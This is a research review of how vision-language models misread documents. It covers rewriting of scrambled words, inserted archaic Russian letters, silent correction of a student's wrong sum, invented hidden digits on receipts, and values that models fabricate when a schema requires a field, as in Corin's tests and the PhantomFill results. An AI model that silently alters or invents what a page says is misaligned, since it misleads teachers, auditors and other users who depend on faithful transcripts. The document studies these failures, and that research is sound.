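Scrambling a few words caused more errors in the rest of the page than in the scrambled words. Lee and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-4B misread or dropped 0.40% of words on the original pages. On the scrambled pages, its error rate on the unaltered words was 2.93%, about seven times as high. Unaltered words far outnumber scrambled ones, so they account for about nine in ten of the model's errors on those pages.

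Testing on clean pages does not reveal this. Qwen3.5-4B and Gemini-3-Flash both had an error rate of 0.35% on the originals, but on scrambled pages their error rates for unaltered words were 2.18% and 0.41%, respectively. olmOCR-2-7B, a specialised model, had the largest relative rise, from 0.42% to 3.76%. The two traditional engines, Tesseract and docTR, stayed below 0.7%.

Lee and colleagues observe that models that rewrite more tend to make more errors on unaltered words, and they suggest a shared mechanism. The random-letter pages make that explanation less convincing. Models almost never recovered the original word from random letters, yet Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on the unaltered words of those pages rose to 1.39%. Perhaps an odd string sometimes makes a model lose its place and skip a phrase or a line. The measure counts skipped words as errors, and the published rates don't separate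 them from misreadings.

### A probe of one model's layers

To find out where rewriting arises, Lee and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-4B a simpler task. They highlighted one word in yellow on each of 500 English pages and asked the model what it was, using the original page and the three altered versions. The model has 36 layers. In every fourth layer and the last, the team recorded two things:

- how much attention the model paid to the image patches of the highlighted word as it chose the first token of its answer
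- how similar the layer's feed-forward output (the result of the step that processes each position separately) was on the altered and original pages, measured at the end of the prompt

They measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between the two output vectors a and b, which is 1 when they point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Up to layer 12, the outputs were nearly identical, with similarities above 0.999. By the last layer, average similarity had fallen to 0.602 for scrambled words, 0.469 for lookalike letters and 0.321 for random letters. Scrambled words received 2.14 times as much attention as the original words in layer 4 and 1.93 times as much in layer 32, with a dip in between.

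The model rewrote 4.9% of the scrambled words, 6.0% of those with lookalike letters and none of the random strings. Of the 20 scrambled words it rewrote, 19 were in the quarter of cases with the highest similarity in the last layer, where it rewrote about 19% of the words.

From this, Lee and colleagues conclude that the model detects the altered word but fails to act on it, and that rewriting happens when the internal representation stays close to that of the original. The evidence is correlational and comes from one model. The attention figures average over all the scrambled words, 95% of which the model did not rewrite, so they don't show that attention rose for the words it did rewrite. In the quarter with nearly all the rewrites, attention was slightly lower than elsewhere.

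The similarity result may also be partly an artifact of the measure. The last layer's state at the end of the prompt largely determines the first token of the answer, so if the model is about to answer "problem" for both pages, its two states should be similar for that reason alone. To show that similarity causes rewriting, researchers would need to change the representation and check whether the answer changes.

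It is also unclear how well the probe's results apply to ordinary transcription. The model copied only 69.2% of the highlighted scrambled words exactly, but it misread 3.95% of scrambled words when transcribing whole pages. The paper doesn't explain the gap.

The probe did uncover another kind of error, which Lee and colleagues call context leakage. In about 4% of the altered cases, the model answered with an unrelated word, usually a prominent one from elsewhere on the page. In an article about disruptive innovation, for example, the model answered "innovation" when the highlighted word was an altered "Leonardo". In a listing for an audiobook on the keto diet, it answered "keto" for "health".

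In the published examples, the model gave the same wrong answer for all three alterations, so it was probably not decoding the altered letters. Lee and colleagues think it falls back on the most salient word in the document when it can no longer recover the target. But 2.8% of its answers for unaltered words were also unrelated to the target, so many of these errors may come from failing to find the highlighted word. A leaked word can be hard to catch because a reviewer who searches the document for it will find it.

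### Short words and small changes

In the FaithC4 probe, the model rewrote 20 scrambled words, all four to seven letters long, and none of the 138 longer ones. Cheng and colleagues found the opposite in SceneFaith, possibly because the two teams altered words differently, though neither tested this. In words of five or more letters, FaithC4's scrambling keeps the first and last letters and shuffles the rest. A five-letter word whose inner letters all differ can be scrambled in only five ways, all fairly close to the original, while a ten-letter one can be scrambled in 40,319 ways, most of which look nothing like it. FaithC4's apparent cutoff at eight letters also rests on only 20 rewrites and could move in a larger sample.

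CHAOS-Bench changes a single character in each of two or three words per page, which should be a hard test if small changes are the easiest to lose. It measures how many of the altered words a model keeps in its transcript. *MonkeyOCRv2* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that six document-reading VLMs from other developers kept between 3.0% and 14.2% of the altered words, and the best version of the paper's own model kept 17.9%.

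These scores are hard to reconcile with the results on FaithC4. MinerU2.5-Pro preserved 6.3% of the altered words in CHAOS-Bench but read almost 99% of FaithC4's scrambled words correctly. The size of the change may explain part of the gap, but the benchmarks also use different pages and scoring. A low score on CHAOS-Bench doesn't prove that a model rewrote the words, because skipped and misread words count the same as corrected ones.

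### Ordinary words in unlikely sentences

Shuffling whole words comes closest to isolating the effect of the running text, because every word keeps its normal spelling. *MinerU-Diffusion* (2026) shuffled a growing share of the words on 112 English pages and rendered the pages again. Models that write one token at a time became sharply less accurate as more words were moved. The accuracy of the paper's own system, which uses diffusion decoding to fill in many positions at once and refine them, stayed nearly constant. This suggests that left-to-right writing contributes to the problem, but the systems differ in other ways too. *Reading or Guessing?* (2026) also separates shuffled words from shuffled letters, using Ancient Greek and Arabic texts.

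Liang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-OCR on the same 112 pages after replacing key nouns, verbs and phrases with absurd ones, keeping the word order. On one page, something published in other issues of the Speaker became "breadboxed in other whispers of the Squeaker", and DeepSeek-OCR read "Squeaker" as "Square". In separate tests, the team swapped two letters in 10% of the words, or filled the page with strings of random upper- and lower-case letters. They ran each test in three modes, of which Tiny compresses the page most and Base least. The table gives the precision of the output.

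| Text on the page | Tiny | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.00% | 95.23% | 97.93% |
| Absurd substitutions | 76.75% | 91.56% | 97.31% |
| Two letters swapped in 10% of words | 78.11% | 88.07% | 93.75% |
| Random letters throughout | 19.84% | 42.12% | 61.70% |

DeepSeek-OCR lost more than 11 points on absurd sentences in Tiny mode but only 0.62 in Base mode. Swapped letters still lowered its Base mode score by 4.18 points. For this model, the sense of the sentence seems to matter mainly when the visual tokens carry little detail, while whether the strings are real words still matters with a better image. The two effects aren't fully separated, because some of the absurd substitutes, such as "breadflutter" for "butterfly", are not real words either.

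The random-letter pages produced much larger losses, both for DeepSeek-OCR and for other models. Qwen2.5-VL-72B fell from 98.69% on the original text to 56.78%, while PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional pipeline, fell from 94.44% to 89.53%. PaddleOCR's score shows that the print was legible. Liang and colleagues conclude that most of DeepSeek-OCR's accuracy in its compressed modes comes from linguistic guessing.

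That conclusion goes too far. Random strings are unlike the models' training data and take more tokens to write, which gives more chances for error. Mixed capitals also remove a clue that ordinary text provides for telling "c" from "C", which differ mostly in size. In the published example, DeepSeek-OCR turned the random strings into other nonsense strings, so these losses mostly don't come from the model restoring expected words. When Lee and colleagues placed a few random strings in otherwise normal English pages, the newer DeepSeek-OCR-2 misread only 3.83% of them.

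### When the page image is smaller

If models use expectations about language to compensate for poor images, the gap between their accuracy on normal and scrambled text should grow as the image gets worse. Liu and colleagues, the MonkeyOCRv2 team, tested this by taking pairs of coherent and character-shuffled text and shrinking them in steps from a resolution of 1,288 to 448. PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, a specialised VLM, was 3.6 points less accurate on the scrambled text than on the coherent text at full resolution, and 31.0 points less accurate at the lowest.

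As with blur in SceneFaith, a fixed prior could produce this pattern without the model giving language more weight on small images. The team also warns that scrambling makes the text unlike the training data and may affect how the model splits it into tokens, so the gap is only a rough measure of dependence on language.

Their comparison of two versions of their own model reveals more about the cause. They trained the vision encoder to support transcription in both versions, and in one they also trained it to preserve enough detail for a second network to redraw the page.

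| Accuracy at the lowest resolution | Coherent text | Scrambled text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without redrawing | 84.7% | 55.4% | 29.3 points |
| With redrawing | 87.4% | 72.1% | 15.3 points |

Redrawing nearly halved the gap and improved accuracy on coherent text. The model also preserved 14.7% of the words altered by one character in CHAOS-Bench, up from 12.1%. Better visual detail therefore reduced dependence on predictable text, although the model still failed to preserve most of the altered words.

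## Document genre, standard clauses and typical values

Readers form expectations from the type of document as well as from the sentence around a word. People who have seen other till receipts expect a list of items followed by a total that equals the sum of the prices. A VLM's training data probably contains many receipts, contracts, old books and exam scripts, so the type of document can shift how the model reads a page even where the neighbouring words give no hint.

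### How genre changes what a model expects

Genre affects a document's spelling, phrasing, layout and values. An 18th-century book contains letters that a modern one lacks, and a contract contains clauses that appear in thousands of others. The amount on an invoice is usually to the right of its label, and a body temperature on a hospital chart is almost always between 35 and 42 °C.

Models seem to use layout in this way. Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) traced the attention of Qwen3-VL-8B through its layers in *UNIKIE-BENCH*, a benchmark of 6,133 documents for extracting named fields. When the field's name appeared on the page, the early layers attended mostly to that label and the deeper layers to its value. This works well on a form with the usual layout, but on a less regular page a model can pick the wrong line. In one error they show, the model took an address from a neighbouring line.

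The effect of genre on the context term can be written as an average over the types of document that the page might be:

P(A | c) = Σ P(g | c) × P(A | g)

Here A is a candidate reading, c is the context, and the sum runs over the possible genres g. The formula makes the simplifying assumption that the rest of the context adds nothing once the genre is known, and a VLM does not compute the sum explicitly. But the formula shows two ways genre can cause an error. A model may give too much weight to the wrong genre, or it may identify the genre correctly but read a document that departs from that genre's norm.

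### Archaic letters in 18th-century Russian books

Peter the Great's reform of 1708–1710 gave Russian printers a new typeface, the Civil font, and dropped several letters of the Church Slavonic alphabet. Levchenko (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR*, tested 12 models on 1,029 pages from 428 books printed in this font between 1752 and 1801. The reference transcriptions keep the original spelling, including the printers' mistakes.

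Several models inserted letters that Russian printers had stopped using decades before the texts were printed, although models trained mostly on modern text might be expected to modernise old spelling. Levchenko calls this error over-historicisation, and GPT-4o made it in 59% of files. The inserted letters include the little yus, the omega and an old form of the letter for "u". They tend to occur in particular places, such as prepositions and prefixes for the omega, and reflexive verb endings for the little yus, where medieval manuscripts use it. This pattern suggests that the errors come more from learned patterns of older spelling than from random confusion of letter shapes.

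| Model | Character error rate | Error rate on period letters | Archaic insertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.23% | 20.70% | In 59% of files |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.90% | 16.94% | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.32% | 15.29% | Minimal |
| o4-mini | 6.87% | 18.38% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 5.81% | 16.40% | Minimal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.94% | 12.86% | Yes |

The character error rate doesn't predict which models insert archaic letters. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest rate in the table but still inserts them, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 have similar rates but differ in this respect. All the models did worse on letters specific to the period than on text in general, and some of those errors modernized the spelling. For example, the Claude models often left out the hard sign at the ends of words, as present-day Russian spelling does.

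The 59% figure may make the problem sound worse than it is, because a file with one inserted letter apparently counts the same as a file with fifty. If each file were a page with 100 places where an archaic letter could go, and the model had an independent 0.9% chance of inserting one at each place, about 59% of pages would contain at least one. But even that rate would be serious for a historian searching the corpus for archaic spellings, since most of the matches could be false.

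Levchenko's explanation is that the training data mixes Church Slavonic, pre-1918 and modern Russian without labelling the periods, so a distinctive old letter becomes a general sign of old text. The formula for genre shows how this could work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives 90% weight to "18th-century book" and 10% to "medieval text", and that a certain preposition begins with omega in 80% of medieval texts and almost never in 18th-century ones. The prior for omega is then 0.10 × 0.80, or 8%, even though the model has mostly identified the right period. If the printed letter is worn or badly inked, that could be enough for the model to read it as omega. Levchenko did not test this explanation. She also suggests that stains and ink showing through the paper lead models to add accents that aren't there.

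She also observes that error types vary with the book's subject, as if models applied different spelling standards to different genres. That would be a genre effect within a single typeface, but the paper gives no error rates for religious books, fiction or science.

Traditional OCR is not an easy alternative here. On a sample of 100 pages, Tesseract had a character error rate of 21.55%, and a Transkribus model trained on similar print had a rate of 26.93%.

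### Every prompt named the period

In the basic prompts, Levchenko also told the models that the image came from an 18th-century Russian book and asked them to preserve "the original Old Russian orthography". "Old Russian" is also a common name for the medieval language, so this wording may itself have encouraged the models to use medieval letters.

Two longer prompts added the book's year, title and place of publication. The English one listed special characters to preserve. The Russian one also described the spelling of the period and stated that the Church Slavonic letters were absent. Several models' character error rates fell by up to 2 percentage points with the Russian prompt, while the longer English prompt made some models worse.

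Levchenko does not break down the archaic insertions by prompt, so the 59% could come from the look of the page, the wording of the request or both. Running the same pages with only the prompt "transcribe this image" would show how much the page contributes. Comparing insertions when the model sees a whole page and a single line would also help, because a single line gives fewer clues about the kind of book it came from. Levchenko tested both modes but reports only overall error rates for them, not rates of archaic insertions. GPT-4o did far better with whole pages (9.23% against 23.75%), and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly better with single lines (5.63% against 7.32%).

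### Greek and Arabic editions

The text of an old book may also have been in the model's training data. Levchenko reduced this risk by using scans that had never been transcribed or published and by keeping them offline, although some of the works may exist in other editions. The risk is much greater for Ancient Greek prose and classical Arabic books, since many of these works have been online for years.

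*Reading or Guessing?* compares five open-weight VLMs with two traditional engines, Tesseract and a version of Kraken trained on similar editions. For the altered-text test, the team changed passages from digital collections of Greek and Arabic works and rendered them as page images, treating the changed text as the correct answer. One series of changes moved whole words, and the other moved characters within or between words. Both ranged from light changes, such as swapping neighbours in 5% of cases, to a complete shuffle. The table gives the median rise in character error rate, in percentage points, from the original text to the most heavily altered text.

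| System | Words moved, Greek | Words moved, Arabic | Characters moved, Greek | Characters moved, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraken | 0.05 | 0.00 | 2.79 | 2.53 |
| Tesseract | −0.01 | −0.38 | 6.05 | 5.65 |
| LightOnOCR-1B | 0.20 | 0.00 | 12.61 | 14.26 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 0.17 | 1.65 | 12.62 | 23.56 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.44 | 1.24 | 16.85 | 10.55 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 0.62 | 0.79 | 17.09 | 11.32 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.35 | 1.02 | 42.45 | 26.24 |

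Moving characters around hurt every VLM more than it hurt either traditional engine, in both languages. But the most extreme version shuffles letters across all the words of a sentence, which leaves no original word to restore. As with the random-letter pages that Liang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-OCR, much of the loss may come from difficulty with unfamiliar strings, which the team acknowledges. In Arabic, moving a letter can also change its shape, but the size of that change did not consistently predict the loss.

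Moving words had little effect, raising no VLM's median error rate by more than 1.65 points. A model reciting a passage from memory would have put the words back in their familiar order and scored badly, so wholesale recitation can't explain much of what these models wrote on clear, freshly rendered pages. The result also makes the sharp losses that *MinerU-Diffusion* reports for shuffled English pages look less general.

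The test does not show whether a model restores a single word from its training on that work or on the language in general. A reader might correct a misspelt word in a line of Plato because the word is common Greek or because the line is famous, and the correction would be the same either way. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test the models on new passages in the same style, written after training ended and altered in the same way, but the study includes no such test.

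It does include a measure of how much the model relied on the page at each token:

gain(t) = log P(t | image, prompt) − log P(t | prompt)

Both probabilities also depend on the text the model has already written. A gain near zero means that the model would have been about as likely to write the token without seeing the page. When olmOCR-2-7B replaced a Greek word with a different one, the median gain was 0.17. If the logarithms are natural, the image made the median token only about 1.2 times as probable. For Qwen3-VL-8B the median was 1.97, or about 7 times. Similar-looking errors can therefore have different causes, with one model mostly writing what was already likely without the image and the other misreading the image. But a low gain isn't enough to determine why the token was already likely, because memory of the work and knowledge of Greek both affect the probability without the image.

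The errors on real scans fit a tendency of VLMs to favour plausible text. In Arabic, 44.5% of the VLMs' misread words were real words, compared with 21.9% for Kraken and 34.3% for Tesseract. Vowel marks may show the influence of genre more directly. Arabic print usually omits most short vowels, but scripture and schoolbooks often include them, so a model has to check the page to know which convention applies. Multiplying the published shares by the total error rates gives 51 to 103 vowel-mark errors per thousand words for the five VLMs, and about 19 for each traditional engine. These figures include both added and omitted marks.

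Unlike the Russian experiment, this one includes models that weren't told the type of text. The prompt for the two Qwen3-VL models described the pages as scholarly editions, but DeepSeek-OCR received only "Free OCR." and LightOnOCR-1B received no text prompt. DeepSeek-OCR and LightOnOCR-1B still lost more than 12 points each when characters moved, so this weakness can occur without a prompt that names the genre.

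### Students' mistakes in mathematics

Readers expect each line of worked mathematics to follow from the one before. Students' exam scripts often contain lines that don't, and teachers need to see those mistakes.

*Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) describes a student who wrote 3 + 2 = 6 while finding the limit of (x² − x − 6)/|x − 3| as x approaches 3 from above. GPT-4.1-mini transcribed the solution three times, using a prompt that did not forbid corrections, and silently corrected the sum on the third run. A grader working from that transcript would have no reason to deduct a mark for the arithmetic.

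The mistake differs from the misspellings in SceneFaith and FaithC4 because "6" is an ordinary symbol, and only the arithmetic makes it unlikely. Sampling can also produce a correction in one run out of three. One example isn't enough to estimate a rate, and handwriting is easier than print to misread for purely visual reasons.

Guo, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *OmniHandwritingOCR*, built a benchmark that could measure this more widely. It includes 30,522 images from more than 6,000 students' mathematics answer sheets, and the labels keep misspellings and miscopied numbers as written. In the published examples, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and InternVL3-78B returned corrected versions, which shows that large models make this error too, but not how often. A model drafted the labels, and experts corrected them in two rounds. Any silent correction the experts missed would remain in the answer key, and a model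 that made the same correction would be marked right.

Ordinary scores can hide the problem. If a solution has 200 symbols and the model changes one digit, its overall overlap with the correct transcription will barely change, although that digit may have been the student's only mistake. Seong, Liermann and colleagues (2026) address this in *When VLMs 'Fix' Students* with PINK, a metric that penalises over-correction. According to a machine-written summary on PulseAugur, an AI news site, they applied it to FERMAT, a set of handwritten solutions with deliberately introduced errors. The models' ranking reportedly differed significantly from their ranking under BLEU, a standard overlap measure, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on faithful transcription. If the summary is right, over-correction is frequent enough to affect which model a school should choose, but a second-hand summary is weak evidence.

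The same assumption affects models' answers to questions about students' work. *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath* (2026) describes a student who drew 12 squares to represent cups of red paint when the correct number was 9. A model answered 9 when asked how many squares the student had drawn. The paper suggests that models assume solutions are free of errors. This was a counting task, like Vo and colleagues' experiments with altered logos, so it is evidence of the general tendency but doesn't show that models miscopy written symbols.

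### Hidden digits on labels, receipts and identity cards

The model could in principle have read what was on the page in the Russian books and the student's sum. But when a fold or glare hides a digit, a model that fills it in is completing hidden text rather than rewriting clear text.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, built the KIE-HVQA benchmark to study this. KIE (key information extraction) is the task of finding particular values in a document. The test set has 400 questions about images of receipts, identity cards and similar documents. Some images come from existing datasets, and the team made others by putting fictional details on cards drawn by an image generator.

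To create each question, they located the individual characters of the answer and then blurred or covered some of them. Two models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, checked crops of the degraded characters to decide whether each was still visible, and a person resolved their disagreements. Every character then falls into one of three classes with its own correct treatment:

- The model should copy a clear character.
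- It should copy a partly hidden character that a person can still recognise, but mark it as damaged.
- It should leave an unrecognisable character blank or mark it as hidden.

Two questions about nutrition labels show what can go wrong. In one, the second digit of the carbohydrate content was hidden, so the page showed 5, a gap and then .1g. He and colleagues report that a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters invented the missing digit and answered 54.1g. In the other, one of the 2s in a sodium content of 224mg was partly covered. GPT-4o read the value correctly but did not mention that the digit was partly covered.

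Even the invented 4 may not be a pure guess. Nutrition labels often have a second column with amounts per serving, which a careful reader could use to calculate the missing digit. A system that did this would be useful if it reported the digit as calculated. If it returned 54.1g without comment, users couldn't distinguish that value from one read from clear print.

The published scores are harder to interpret than the examples. They are based on the edit distance between the model's answer and the correct one, and higher scores are better. Each published score is an average over the three parts of the benchmark.

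| Model | Clear characters | Degraded characters | Whole answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.78 | 36.13 | 31.74 | 30.21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.77 | 33.73 | 26.17 | 26.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.94 | 34.64 | 33.53 | 35.03 |
| InternVL3-38B | 13.11 | 19.75 | 12.98 | 15.28 |
| InternVL3-78B | 6.09 | 8.59 | 6.43 | 7.04 |
| He and colleagues' trained model | 55.45 | 61.34 | 57.35 | 58.05 |

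The last row is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that the team trained to recognise and mark damaged characters, first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. Its average is almost 28 points above GPT-4o's and 23 above Gemini 2.5 Pro's, the best of the other models. It did about as well as the original Qwen model on ordinary questions from an older benchmark, so learning to report damage did little harm to its general performance.

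These scores do not show that GPT-4o invents two-thirds of hidden characters. It scored only 22.78 on the clear characters, yet it scored 163 out of 200 on ordinary key information extraction. Models that read clear text well elsewhere probably lost points here because they did not produce the expected markings, which the trained model had practised. The larger InternVL3 model scored less than half as much as the smaller one, which also supports this explanation. The rows for two Qwen2.5-VL models of very different size are identical in all 16 columns, which appears to be a copying error.

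Edit distance also penalises an invented digit only slightly. If the correct answer marks the hidden digit with a single placeholder, 54.1g differs from it in one character out of five and still gets 80% for similarity. The share of unrecognisable characters that a model fills in anyway would be more useful, but the table doesn't report it.

Privacy redaction also hides text. Ji and colleagues show a medical receipt from UNIKIE-BENCH with personal details blacked out. Some models returned plausible names that did not appear in the visible text, and others returned unrelated numbers as the receipt number, the total or the billing time. This is only one document, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur. The prompt also listed the fields to fill in, so the genre may not be the only cause.

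The chance of guessing missing text correctly depends on what is missing. A model guessing one hidden digit at random will be right one time in ten, whereas a guess at a blacked-out surname will almost always be wrong. Typical values are riskier because the guess is often right. If a prescription's dose is legible but its frequency isn't, "twice daily" may be correct for most patients, and an occasional check against the original would probably not reveal that the model was guessing.

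### Totals that don't add up

A receipt with a wrong printed total would test whether a model rewrites a clearly printed number. If the items add up to 38.95 but the printed total is 39.85, an auditor needs the transcript to show 39.85.

Standard extraction benchmarks are poorly suited to testing whether a model reads a total or calculates it, because their totals generally add up. In a sample receipt from UNIKIE-BENCH, the items sum to the printed subtotal of 35.74, and adding the tax of 3.21 gives the printed total of 38.95. A model that calculated this total would score the same as one that read it, so high accuracy on such receipts is weak evidence of what the model would do with a wrong total.

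The student's 3 + 2 = 6 suggests that models might correct totals too, but the language prior is usually weaker for totals. The prior for "5" after "3 + 2 =" is very strong because that sum appears so often in text. Few texts contain the sum of four particular prices, so a model would have to do the addition, at least implicitly, to assign a high probability to 38.95. Models should be most likely to correct totals on short receipts with round prices, such as two items at 5.00 and a printed total of 12.00. This is a prediction from the formula, not a finding.

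Other errors can look like corrected totals. Ji and colleagues describe a model that confused two fields and returned the net total when asked for the gross amount. In another of their examples, a model read a printed tax of 2.32 as 4.32. They class this as a misread digit, and if the receipt added up, a model correcting the arithmetic would have kept 2.32. A better test would put the same image of the total on two receipts, one whose items add up to it and one whose items don't. If models changed the total more often on the second receipt, and changed it to the correct sum, arithmetic would be the likely cause.

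### Standard clauses in contracts

Contracts probably have some of the most predictable wording of any genre, because lawyers deliberately reuse it. Yet a small departure from the usual wording can matter a great deal. A tenant's notice period of 90 days, where 30 is usual, may have been negotiated at length, and a missing "not" can reverse who is liable.

Lee and colleagues name legal document analysis as one use where silent correction is a concern, but they tested only web pages, scientific papers and GitHub documents. UNIKIE-BENCH contains 415 contracts in English and Chinese, but a language model generated them. Their clauses are therefore probably typical, and the benchmark's scores can't show what happens when a clause is unusual. None of the studies described above changed a standard clause in a contract and measured what a model returned, so the claim that VLMs insert boilerplate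 into legal text is an inference from results on misspelt words, old letters and students' sums.

The inference is plausible because boilerplate is so repetitive that a model may be nearly certain of the next word, and an unusual clause reads as fluently as the standard one. But contracts also contain many unusual numbers, and a model trained on them may have learned that notice periods vary. Its preference for standard wording could then be much weaker for numbers than for fixed phrases such as "null and void".

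A document version of SceneFaith's paired scenes would settle the question. Researchers would typeset a clause with one altered word or number, save it as an image, and paste that image at the same position into a contract of the matching type, a private letter, and a list of unrelated sentences. The model would transcribe each page in full, and the researchers would classify its version of the clause as literal, standard or other.

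Using the same pixels simplifies the log-odds formula. Let S be the standard wording and U the unusual wording on the page. The visual term is the same in both documents, so it cancels when one log-odds is subtracted from the other:

log-odds(contract) − log-odds(letter) = log( P(S | contract) / P(U | contract) ) − log( P(S | letter) / P(U | letter) )

Only the context then differs, though this is approximate because a VLM's visual tokens mix information from across the page. If the model's token probabilities are available, they would show a shift towards the standard wording even on pages where the final transcript is correct.

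The altered clause should contain only ordinary words, so that a preference for real words can't explain the result. Half the clauses should keep the standard wording, to check that models don't just misread one number as the other. The documents should have the same amount of text before the clause, because a model's transcript of earlier pages or paragraphs becomes part of its context. A further version could keep the headings, numbering and signature block but replace the surrounding sentences with neutral ones, to test whether the look of a contract is enough to bias the reading.

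The test would also need to be fairly large. If a model rewrote 1% of altered clauses in letters and 3% in contracts, a standard power calculation shows that researchers would need roughly 400 to 800 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, depending on how often the same clauses fail in both settings. SceneFaith's 150 pairs could easily miss an effect of that size, even though a firm processing 10,000 unusual contract clauses would get 300 of them wrong.

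## Requested fields that the document does not contain

A user may ask a model for a field that the document doesn't contain, such as the payment term on an invoice that has none. Corin (2024), in *VLM data extraction with Protobufs*, described extracting data from documents with a Protobuf, a formal description of a message's fields that software services use to exchange data. His follow-up post, *VLMs Hallucinate*, tests what models do when some of those fields have no value. The post covers Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the GPT-4o version of 6 August 2024, so it dates from August 2024 or later.

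Corin took a realistic fake receipt and deleted the amounts for subtotal, tax and total, leaving their labels in place. He had made the three fields optional, so the models could have left them out. He tested two models with four versions of the schema. All eight runs were correct on the complete receipt, but five of the eight runs on the altered receipt returned at least one of the missing amounts. He then repeated the altered-receipt test three times, and 13 of the 24 runs failed. The basic schema failed every time, while a version that appears to add comments on the items failed once in six runs.

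When Corin deleted the labels as well as the amounts, only two of eight runs failed. A printed label with no amount beside it may therefore make a model more likely to supply one, though eight runs are too few to be sure. Some of the returned amounts could have been right, since a model can calculate a subtotal from the items, but in a transcript they would still be invented values because the receipt doesn't show them. The test used one fake receipt and two models that are now old, so it shows that the error can happen but not how often current models make it.

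### How a request implies an answer

A field name alone suggests that the document has a value for it. *Fill in the Blanks* (2026) notes that an ordinary VLM writes every key, brace and quotation mark of its JSON output, although the schema has already fixed them. When the model reaches the tax field for Corin's receipt, its context ends with `"tax":`, which was probably followed by a value in most of the JSON it saw in training. To overcome that expectation, the model has to recognize from the image that no tax appears anywhere on the page, which is harder than reading a digit that is there.

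In JSON Schema, the most common language for writing these requests, "required" means only that the key must appear in the output. The field's type determines whether the value may be null. If the tax field is required and its type is "number", no valid output can show that the receipt has no tax line. A model could write 0, but that would mean the tax was zero.

A closed list of options, called an enum, excludes every value that its author didn't anticipate. If the options are "Net 15", "Net 30", "Net 60" and "Net 90", a model can't correctly report an invoice that has no payment term or one that prints "Net 80 days". A minimum count can also rule out the correct answer. If the schema requires at least three discounts and the invoice gives one, a valid answer must include two entries that the invoice doesn't support.

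The remedy is an escape value, such as null or "insufficient evidence", which the model can return when it has no answer. The extraction prompts in *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) require an empty string for anything missing. *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting structured data from images, includes a prompt with a riskier rule. It requires models to fill a missing required string with "#" unless the schema supplies a default, and to fill a missing value from a closed list with the first option. A user can recognise "#" as a placeholder. But if the first option is "Net 15", a model that follows the prompt will return a payment term of 15 days for every invoice without one.

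### A schema in the prompt and a schema in the decoder

A schema given only as prompt text changes the probabilities of the model's next tokens, but the model can still write null where the schema forbids it, leave out a key, or explain in a sentence that the value is missing.

Constrained decoding enforces the schema while the model writes. Software converts the schema into a grammar and, at each step, works out which tokens the grammar allows. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

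P′(t) = P(t) / Σ P(u) for an allowed token t, and 0 otherwise

The sum runs over all allowed tokens u. Suppose, with invented numbers and each option treated as one token, that an invoice has no payment term and the model gives null a probability of 95%, "Net 30" 4% and "Net 60" 1%. If the grammar doesn't allow null, "Net 30" rises to 0.04/0.05, or 80%, and "Net 60" to 20%. The output then contains a payment term that the model had rated very unlikely, and it doesn't show the original 95% for null.

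Enforcing an output grammar guarantees the form of the output, even when every output of that form is false. If the grammar allows null, the choice between null and an invented value depends on the model's probabilities, which may still favour the invented value.

### PhantomFill's three answer formats

In PhantomFill, a benchmark from July 2026, Usman varied the answer format and kept the question and the input the same. The inputs were 40 social media posts with counts of likes and replies but no text from the replies. One post, for example, had 12,400 likes and 870 replies. Each of 13 models had to describe how people had reacted, which nobody could know from the input. The three formats were:

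- free prose of two to four sentences
- a JSON schema with an escape value for every field, either "insufficient_evidence" or null
- a JSON schema with required fields and no escape value, including a closed list of sentiments, a list of themes with a minimum count, and a representative quote

Code scored the JSON answers by checking for concrete values. A language model judged the prose answers and agreed with a second judge in 93% of cases. Most cells of the table are based on 40 trials.

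| Model | Invented an answer in prose | With escape values | With required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Five other open models | 95–100% | 100% | 100% |

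When asked for information that the document did not contain, GPT-5.5 invented an answer in one of 40 trials in prose, never when the fields allowed an escape value, and every time when the fields were required and had no escape value. Since it almost never invented answers in the other two formats, the required fields must have caused the inventions.

Usman concludes more generally that the form itself causes hallucination, but most of the other models don't show this clearly. The nine open models already invented reactions in 65% to 100% of their prose answers, which left little room for a schema to raise the rate. Among them, Gemma 4 e4B rose the most, from 65% to 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better with a schema than without one. The comparison between prose and JSON also mixes two scoring methods.

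When fields were required, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to fill them in all 40 times and explained why in prose, so it invented nothing. Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials. These refusals are honest, but a program that expects JSON will treat them as a crash. GPT-5.5 with escape values was the only combination that never invented an answer or broke the format.

### Open models and the escape value

Eight of the nine open models invented answers at least 92% of the time, even when an escape value gave them a valid way to decline. The ninth, Gemma 4 26B, avoided inventing an answer in 40% of its trials with escape values, compared with 12% in prose, so Usman's claim that all nine ignore the escape value is slightly too strong.

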